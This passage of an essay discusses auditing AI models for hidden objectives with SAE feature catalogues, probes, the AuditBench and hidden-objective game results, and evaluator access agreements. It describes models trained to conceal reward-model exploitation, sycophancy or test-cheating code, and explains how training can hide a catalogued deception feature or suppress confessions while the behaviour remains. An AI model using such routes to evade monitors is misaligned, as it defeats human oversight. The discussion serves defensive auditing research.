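This tool could make part of a catalogue unnecessary. An auditor can read an explanation without looking up an entry, even when the explanation describes something no curator has listed. Comparing models is harder. If one model's explanation contains "constructed scenario" and another's contains "a user checking my answers", somebody has to decide whether these are the same thing before comparing how often they occur. A catalogue could at least supply fixed headings for counting them.

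### Whether feature tools help auditors find hidden behavior

Anthropic's researchers knew their own models well, so the hidden-objective game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 is a better test. The four teams knew neither the model's objective nor how the model had acquired it. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, and Marks and colleagues had trained the model to conceal it.

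Three teams could examine the model's internals and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included SAEs, attacks on the model's behavior and analysis of the training data. That data contained documents describing the flaws the model had learned to exploit, so a team could make substantial progress by reading them. The game is good evidence for giving auditors broad access, but much weaker evidence for SAEs, because the teams that had them also had the data.

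Human teams cannot repeat an auditing game, so later benchmarks use AI agents as auditors. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or writing code that passes tests without solving the problem. They taught each behavior in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models in all.

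The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. Each combination of target model and tool had 16 runs.

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with many prompts generated automatically | 58.0% |
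| The model writes the user's next message, with many prompts generated automatically | 53.2% |
| Openings that the model's answer must begin with, generated automatically | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to activations. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. As a group, the five tools that use activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one type, models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points better without these tools.

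SAEs made a clear difference in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one such model, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with SAEs. The SAEs helped because latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. But with each of three other tools, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs on the same model.

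Sometimes the agent had the right latent but didn't use it. For the model that cheats on code tests, the SAE tool reported a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as agents improve. The agent ran on Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best current models, so the gap may already be smaller.

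*AuditBench* comes close to testing a catalogue but leaves out the most important part, a record of how active each latent normally is across models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released the SAE in January 2025 for the ordinary Llama model, so like a frozen catalogue, it had no latents made specially for the hidden behaviors. The tool ran the altered model on 50 general prompts and listed the most active latents at each position, after filtering out positions where they seemed unrelated. It did not show which latents were unusually active compared with other models, so the agent had to guess what was normal.

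The general prompts are another limitation. One set of models gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. No activation tool helped the agent find this, probably because the prompts didn't trigger the behavior. When another tool made two of these models write users' messages, some of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. A catalogue would need to come with varied test text, or the features it lists could fail to activate for the same reason.

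Some evidence suggests that comparison helps. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compared models with their unaltered versions, and its agents did far better with the results of that comparison than by chatting. Wu and Che's residual ranked a latent for the planted objective first in every run. Both studies, like *AuditBench*, used narrow training that leaves a strong trace. None of this shows that a catalogue would reveal a goal that developed gradually in ordinary training.

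### Probes trained for each model

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which developed Gemma Scope, tested whether SAEs were competitive on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Many of the requests included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training data. They expected SAEs to do well on this unfamiliar material because a detector that uses a few meaningful latents should pick up fewer accidental patterns.

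Instead, a linear probe on the raw activations did best. On unfamiliar examples, it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time (an AUROC of 0.999). The best single latent could not fit the training examples. A detector with about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

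SAE latents don't capture some of the relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction, its score on the unfamiliar examples was 0.048 lower than that of a probe trained on the original activations. It would rank about one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 for the original probe. A catalogue built from SAEs would also miss some of this information.

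*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that adding SAE-based detectors to a set of simpler ones did not consistently improve performance. Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, and they made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They also cite work by the evaluation group Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAEs at detecting deceptive behavior.

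They are less sure why the latents failed. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no single latent for it. Or the model may represent it simply, but the SAE learned it badly or missed it. Better SAEs would help only in the second case. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* accepts that a future form of SAE may prove useful, and *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* calls the recent dismissal of SAEs an overcorrection. But SAEs recovered few of the true features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, so improving them may take more than small changes to the present designs.

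In an early version of the DeepMind experiment, one of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked their data and found that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and similar faults before training the final probes, so the SAE probably contributed to the probe's excellent score. They add that simpler methods might have found the same faults, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that this was true of its own data.

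Probes need labelled examples, which nobody can supply for an unsuspected goal, so an SAE is more useful for suggesting what an audit should look for. For a known risk, the DeepMind results make a probe the better default.

A catalogue could include both shared latents and the material needed to train probes. A probe trained on Gemma won't work on Llama because the coordinates differ, but the same labelled text can quickly train a probe for either model. For known risks, the most valuable part of an entry may be this text, the instructions for training a probe, and the scores that reference models obtained. The shared latent would be a second source of evidence. I expect this approach to be more accurate than a single set of universal features, though less elegant.

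Deception would still be difficult to label. Researchers can label a request as harmful just by reading it, but to label an answer as deceptive they need to know that the model represented the truth and said something else. They can instruct a model to lie, but a probe trained on instructed lies may learn to detect the instruction rather than the lying.

### Why one feature is not enough for a verdict

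Doctors make a similar judgement when they look for the DNA repair defect associated with SBS3. Degasperi and colleagues warned in 2020 that relying on a single signature gives many false positives, and the false SBS3 calls in myeloma are an example.

HRDetect, which Davies and colleagues introduced in 2017, combines six measurements. They come from several types of mutation:

| Measurement | Weight |
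|---|---|
| Share of deletions with short matching sequences at their ends | 2.398 |
| SBS3 | 1.611 |
| Rearrangement signature 3 | 1.153 |
| Rearrangement signature 5 | 0.847 |
| Index of lost and unbalanced chromosome segments | 0.667 |
| SBS8 | 0.091 |

HRDetect takes logarithms and puts each measurement on a common scale, z, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. With w for the weights, the probability of a defect is

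p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), with s = −3.364 + Σ wᵢ zᵢ

A tumour counts as defective if p is above 0.7. Suppose SBS3 is two standard deviations above average and everything else is average. Then s is −0.14 and p is 0.46, so the test is negative despite the high SBS3. If the deletions are also one standard deviation above average, p rises to 0.91 and the test is positive. In the original breast cancer study, HRDetect found 98.7% of the tumours with defects in BRCA1 or BRCA2, the two best-known genes for this kind of repair.

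Combining the measurements works because they can fail for different reasons. A refitting program may confuse SBS3 with another flat signature, but that mistake does not create deletions with matching ends. An auditor who finds three deception latents in one dictionary has much less protection against error, since a fault in the training text or the SAE could affect all three. It would be better to combine a latent with a probe trained on separate text, a suppression experiment, and the model's behavior in conversations the auditor did not use to find the latent.

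An auditor could go further and learn the weights from examples, as HRDetect's developers did from tumours whose repair status they knew. The 56 models in *AuditBench* are an obvious place to start. But the activation tools helped on one type of model there and did harm on others, so weights learned from one way of planting behavior could be wrong for another. They might be even less accurate for a model whose faults nobody planted. Until auditors have examples of unplanted faults, a written rule would be safer than a numerical score. For instance, the rule could forbid a report from describing a model as deceptive unless a latent, a probe and a behavioral experiment all support the claim.

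### Who can read the activations

An auditor needs a model's activations to use a catalogue, but companies that sell access to closed models normally provide only text. An outside auditor can therefore use a catalogue on Llama or Gemma but not on the most capable models, where a hidden goal would do the most damage.

Two agreements from late 2026 give outsiders more access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This access could well include activations, because Anthropic's staff used them to audit Opus 4.6.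 It would still help if the terms included a specific right to run a catalogue on a model, since a general promise of internal tools does not guarantee one.

OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, and only Goodfire's assignment explicitly covers model internals. The other three mainly examine behavior, training and monitoring. The table draws on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and on two of the assessors' announcements: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

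| Assessor | Task | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer (six people, four months) | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, records of training interventions, monitoring systems |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Answers from checkpoints, training and test transcripts, monitoring records |
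| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests (six weeks) | A handful of models, their unedited written reasoning, selected tests, earlier transcripts |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment | Model internals |

Goodfire has the clearest access to activations of any of the assessors, but its role is the least public and its work is the least like an independent audit. It will publish some of what it learns, but its findings go primarily to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and will send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. However, it says its access is not "employee-like", and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

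Publication is also difficult at Anthropic, which cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in categories that include model architecture. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative but left METR free to state its main conclusions. That assessment concerned the pace of research, not features, but a catalogue finding could easily be redacted too. The file that attaches a model to a catalogue has one row for each coordinate of the model's residual stream, so publishing it would reveal the stream's width.

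Auditors could avoid much of this conflict by doing the work inside the company. Wu and Che's panel consists of open models, so an embedded assessor could run it on the company's computers, fit the closed model there, and take out only the results. For the test-awareness feature, these might be the share of conversations in which it was active, the figures for the reference models, and the effect of suppressing it. Readers would have to trust the assessor about the rest, which would be easier if the software were public and a second assessor had repeated the measurement.

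Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model misses risks that arise earlier, when the company is already using the model internally. Attaching several checkpoints to one frozen catalogue would show when a feature became stronger, which could help an assessor find the part of the training responsible.

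### Publishing the catalogue without spoiling it

COSMIC can publish its whole catalogue because tumours aren't trained to pass tests. A developer with a public catalogue of AI model features could penalise its model's deception feature during training, perhaps with good intentions. If d is the feature's direction and x is an activation, the penalty might be μ(d · x)², where μ sets its weight. Training can reduce this penalty to zero by making the model honest, or by moving the same information to a direction perpendicular to d. An auditor who checked only the catalogued feature would find it inactive in both cases.

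*AuditBench* reports a similar result from a simpler test. Sheshadri and colleagues collected prompts that made their models confess, then trained the models to give unrevealing answers to them. Confessions became much rarer, but the hidden behaviors remained. A second method, which also penalised confessions directly, was more effective, and it produced the models on which activation tools hurt the agent's results. These results show that developers can suppress confessions without removing the behavior, but not how a model would respond to a penalty on d, because the training targeted answers rather than features.

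A developer could also spoil the test by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues gave some of their models a behaviour just by training them on 40,000 invented documents about it. Later models will probably be trained on public audit reports and test conversations, and may then recognise the tests. A test-awareness feature would become more active on that text for reasons that have little to do with how the model behaves elsewhere.

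Keeping the whole catalogue secret would be a poor solution. Developers have their own activations and can train their own dictionaries, so one determined to suppress a feature could still do it. Secrecy would also prevent outside researchers from finding mistakes, as Jin and colleagues did with SBS40 by reanalysing published results. A small group of companies and approved auditors would decide what counts as a deception feature, and nobody else could check their decisions.

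It would be better to publish the entries, their evidence and the software, but withhold some of the test text. Auditors could also keep a private dictionary trained from another seed on different text. Dictionaries from different training runs agree poorly, which makes curation harder but would help here, because a developer who had suppressed the public latents would not know all of the private ones. After training ended, an auditor could fit a new probe on the withheld text. If the public deception latent had stopped activating but the new probe still detected deception easily, the model would still hold the information outside that latent. The probe could miss the information if the model no longer represented it along a single direction.

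Developers should also say which catalogue entries they used in training. Using features to correct a model is legitimate, and Goodfire's work at OpenAI may lead to that, but those features are then weaker evidence that the correction worked. Apollo Research could check what a developer says because it has access to records of training interventions, but an assessor who sees only the finished model would have to take the developer's word for it.
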